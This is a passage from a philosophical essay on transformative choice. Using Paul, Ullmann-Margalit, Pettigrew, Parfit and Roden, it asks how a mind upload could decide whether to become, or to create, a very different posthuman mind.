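Even if an agent can describe a change to itself, that change may alter the preferences it would use to judge the result. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asked readers to imagine having a single chance to become vampires. Friends who have already become vampires say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand what it is like. Their testimony is hard to use because they now have the preferences of vampires.

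Paul called an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they most care about. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent. Under standard decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value. But they cannot easily assign a value to an experience they are unable to imagine, and their present preferences may not survive it. According to Oxford University Press's summary (2021), Paul concludes that, on some common assumptions, people may have no satisfactory reasons for making such choices.

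Paul suggested that people could choose a new life partly to discover what it is like. The upload could turn itself into the mind without language for this reason, even if it didn't know in advance whether it would enjoy the result. But curiosity would also be a reason to become a mind in constant terror, which the upload has presumably never been. The upload therefore needs something besides curiosity to rule out the horrible options and choose among the rest.

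Ullmann-Margalit had discussed decisions of this kind decades earlier under the name "opting". She listed four features: the decision is likely to transform the person's central beliefs and desires, it is irrevocable, the person knows both of these things when making it, and the rejected option keeps a "shadow presence" because people go on measuring the life they chose against the one they gave up. One of her tentative examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry the woman he loved.

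She contrasted opting with converting. A convert does not feel that there is a real choice to make, and afterwards regards their old life as wrong or wicked. If the upload became a mind that despised everything it had been, we might not be able to tell from its behaviour whether it had weighed up the change or felt that it had no alternative.

The upload could make its decision less final by keeping a copy of its old self, but the new mind would still have to want to restore that copy. A timer could restore the old self automatically, but if the new mind wanted to go on living, replacing it would be hard to distinguish from killing it.

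Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, mentions a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. Eventually he had a child, became boring himself and was happy. He had not wanted the preferences of a boring parent, but he approved of them once he had them. Ullmann-Margalit asks who is entitled to say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf.

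### Giving the later self a vote

Pettigrew argues that both the earlier and the later self should have a say. He came to the problem while trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He proposed that a person in this position should think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values, and choose by a weighted average of those values.

Suppose the upload is deciding whether to turn itself into the mind without language, and the two selves would score the options as follows:

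| | Present self | Posthuman self |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 2 |
| Change | 3 | 9 |

If *w* is the weight of the present self, the posthuman self has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The averages are then:

Stay: 6*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 4*w*

Change: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

The two scores are equal when *w*, the present self's weight, is 0.7. Changing scores higher below that weight, and staying scores higher above it. With equal weights, for example, staying scores 4 and changing scores 6. If the present self has a weight of 0.9, staying scores 5.6 and changing scores 3.6.

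The result depends heavily on the weight, and Pettigrew devotes the second part of his book to how people should set it. One could weight each self by how long it lasts. If the upload has existed for 200 years and expects its posthuman self to last another 1,800, the present self gets a weight of only 0.1, and the calculation strongly favors changing.

Another possibility comes from Parfit, who thought that people could reasonably care less about a future self if fewer memories, intentions and character traits connected them to it. A mind without language might have few such connections to the upload. If the upload therefore gave that mind a weight of only 0.2, it should stay as it is. The scores give no reason to prefer either rule. If the upload adopts whichever rule its present values favour, those values effectively decide the outcome, even though the posthuman self's scores are formally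 counted.

The calculation also assumes that a point is worth the same to both selves. Suppose the posthuman self merely uses larger numbers, so that two of its points are worth one of the present self's. Its scores should then be halved from 2 and 9 to 1 and 4.5, and changing scores higher only if the present self's weight is below about 0.54.

Pettigrew discusses several ways of making scales comparable, including a "Zero-One Rule". Such a rule adjusts each self's scale so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. With only two options, each self gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other, so the present self needs a weight of more than half for its favourite to win. But the rule counts a mild preference as heavily as a desperate one. People can at least compare the strength of their preferences by noticing what makes each other cry or lose sleep. The upload might share no such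 signs with a mind that thinks without language.

It is also doubtful that the posthuman self's score of 2 for staying should count, because that self will never exist if the upload stays as it is. If we count only the selves that would exist under each option, staying scores 6 and changing still scores 9 − 6*w*, so changing scores higher only if the present self's weight *w* is below 0.5.

To count this way, we would have to know where zero lies on the posthuman self's scale as well as how much a point is worth. If both selves vote on both options, adding 2 points to all of the posthuman self's scores doesn't change which option wins, but if the posthuman self votes only on changing, the same 2 points raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625.

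Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, goes further and argues that only people's feelings about a life while they are leading it count, not how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. On a simple reading of this view, the upload should change, however much it dislikes the idea now, because it rates staying at 6 and its posthuman self would rate changing at 9.

That reading would also recommend becoming like the hedonistic chess player, which succeeds by being pleased with every position. But Bykvist is writing about prudence, which concerns what is good for the person who chooses. If the upload would not survive the change, the posthuman self's 9 would belong to someone else.

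Blackford thinks people may have no alternative to choosing by their current values. He adds that those values usually include some openness to change, which is why people can often cope with transformative choices in everyday life. He doubts that this openness is enough for radical enhancement, which is unprecedented, and sees some reason to proceed in small steps. The upload could do this by learning to think without language for an hour at a time while keeping its old abilities. Small steps make it easier to notice a mistake, but they can still lead to a mind that the original upload would have rejected.

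### Wanting a kind of being to exist

If the upload builds the new mind as a separate being, the upload does not have to survive a transformation. It may want the new mind to exist for that mind's own sake, but it is hard to say in what sense being created would benefit the mind.

Parfit (1984) called the difficulty the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child, although she is too young to give it a good start in life. If she waited several years, she would have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. If she goes ahead and the child has a life worth living, she has not made this child worse off, because it would not have existed had she waited. Yet she still seems to have had a reason to wait.

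Pettigrew gives a similar example. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer around age forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she did not have a different one. Her future gladness seems a poor reason to conceive now, because she would also love a child she conceived later.

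The problem also affects someone who designs minds. Suppose the upload can build either a mind that is often bored or one that is usually absorbed in what it is doing. If it builds the bored mind, and that mind's life is worth living, the mind cannot complain that the upload should have made it the other one. Similarly, Carlsmith's bystander did not harm Bob by creating him instead of Alice. Vaccari notes that trying to benefit future people by altering the species raises the same problem, because the alterations help determine which people will exist.

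Parfit thought it matters which child the girl has. He thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than others would have had. This seems plausible, and it gives the upload a reason to build the absorbed mind, one that does not depend on making any particular mind better off.

The upload could also want the new mind to exist for reasons that have little to do with the mind's welfare, such as wanting company or someone to continue the upload's work in geometry. These desires make sense, but the upload should not act on them if it expects the mind to be miserable. The upload could not use the non-identity problem as an excuse, because a being can reasonably complain about a life not worth living, even if it could not have had a better one.

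### Judging one kind better than another

Comparing the girl's two possible children is fairly easy because much the same things would make either child's life go well. A comparison between two very different kinds of mind needs a standard that applies to both, and Roden thought humans might not have one.

In his 2013 essay, he described a "posthuman impasse". Human technology might produce posthumans, and the consequences could be enormous, so people seem to have a duty to evaluate the possibility in advance, which he called "accounting". But posthumans might be so strange that nobody could tell whether their lives were worthwhile, which would make accounting impossible. People could instead ignore posthumans when they assess new technology, which he called "discounting", but that would be irresponsible.

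Roden took an example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. In a system called Economics 2.0, software agents trade too quickly for anyone with a continuous personal consciousness to keep up. A log of transactions replaces the first-person point of view, and the system breaks up inhabited planets to put their material to more "productive" use. Stross could decide that this was dreadful because he had invented it, but people who met real posthumans would have to make their own judgment.

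Some conscious beings might not experience themselves as persistent subjects. Roden suggested that such a being might be unable to think of itself as having a life that could go better or worse. Liberal ethics values the ability to form and revise a conception of a good life, and it is unclear how that standard could apply to a being without a sense of self.

Roden argued that nobody can predict what posthumans will be like until the process that creates them has run its course, though he thought humans could in principle understand them. He concluded that if people need to evaluate posthumans, and can do so only once some exist, they have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. In his 2011 abstract, he preferred becoming posthuman to merely watching, because those who became posthuman might be able to shape posthuman life.

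One could object that some disconnections might be disastrous for humans. According to the precautionary principle, the burden of proof then falls on those who want to take the risk. They could not meet it, because on Roden's own account nobody can show in advance that a disconnection will go well.

Roden replied that if the principle forbids every technology with uncertain long-term effects, it is self-defeating, because it would forbid almost any decision about technology, including a decision to give one up. A more reasonable version would require some evidence of harm before people took precautions. But he thought this evidence would not be available until the technology was nearly capable of producing a disconnection. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted the effects of computer programming from the work of the logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege. Even cautious people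 would therefore have to get close to a disconnection to identify the danger.

This is a good argument against banning research at an early stage. It does not show that people should create posthumans, because they could stop once they were close enough to recognise a danger. In an earlier version, Roden claimed that precaution makes sense only if people know the worst case, which they don't in this area. But people don't need to know the worst case to take precautions against an outcome that is bad enough, such as human extinction, which Roden himself mentioned.

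The reasons against finding something out can also outweigh an interest in knowing it. Someone who wants to know whether a mushroom is poisonous could find out by eating it, but the risk of being poisoned is a stronger reason not to.

Observing posthumans would provide facts about them but no standard for judging them. Suppose two people study Economics 2.0 for years. One cares only about how efficiently it uses resources, and the other cares whether anyone in it is happy. They may agree on every detail of how it works and still disagree about whether it is better than the society it replaced. Becoming part of Economics 2.0 might give them a new standard, but they would then face Ullmann-Margalit's question about whose judgement should count.

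Roden mentioned the possibility of beings that could think both in sentences and in some non-linguistic format. The upload could learn more from such a being than from a mind that had lost language, because it could ask the being what each way of thinking was like. If the being preferred one way of thinking, that would still be the preference of a third kind of mind, and the upload would have to decide how much weight to give it.

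If the upload has a standard that applies to both kinds, it can compare them. For example, it cares about suffering, so it can say that a mind that suffers less is better in that respect. If it asks whether the mind without language is better than its own but has no standard in mind, its question is incomplete, like asking whether one town is further away than another without saying from where.

The upload can ask more definite questions about becoming or building the mind. It can ask whether it would survive the change, and whether the things it cares about now would go better or worse. If it built the mind separately, it could ask whether that mind would have a life worth living and whether the mind would endanger anyone else. The answers may be hard to find, but the upload already has values by which to judge them. A moral realist would add that some standard applies to every kind of mind,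 whether or not anyone has discovered it. The question of which kind is better would then be complete, though the upload might never answer it.
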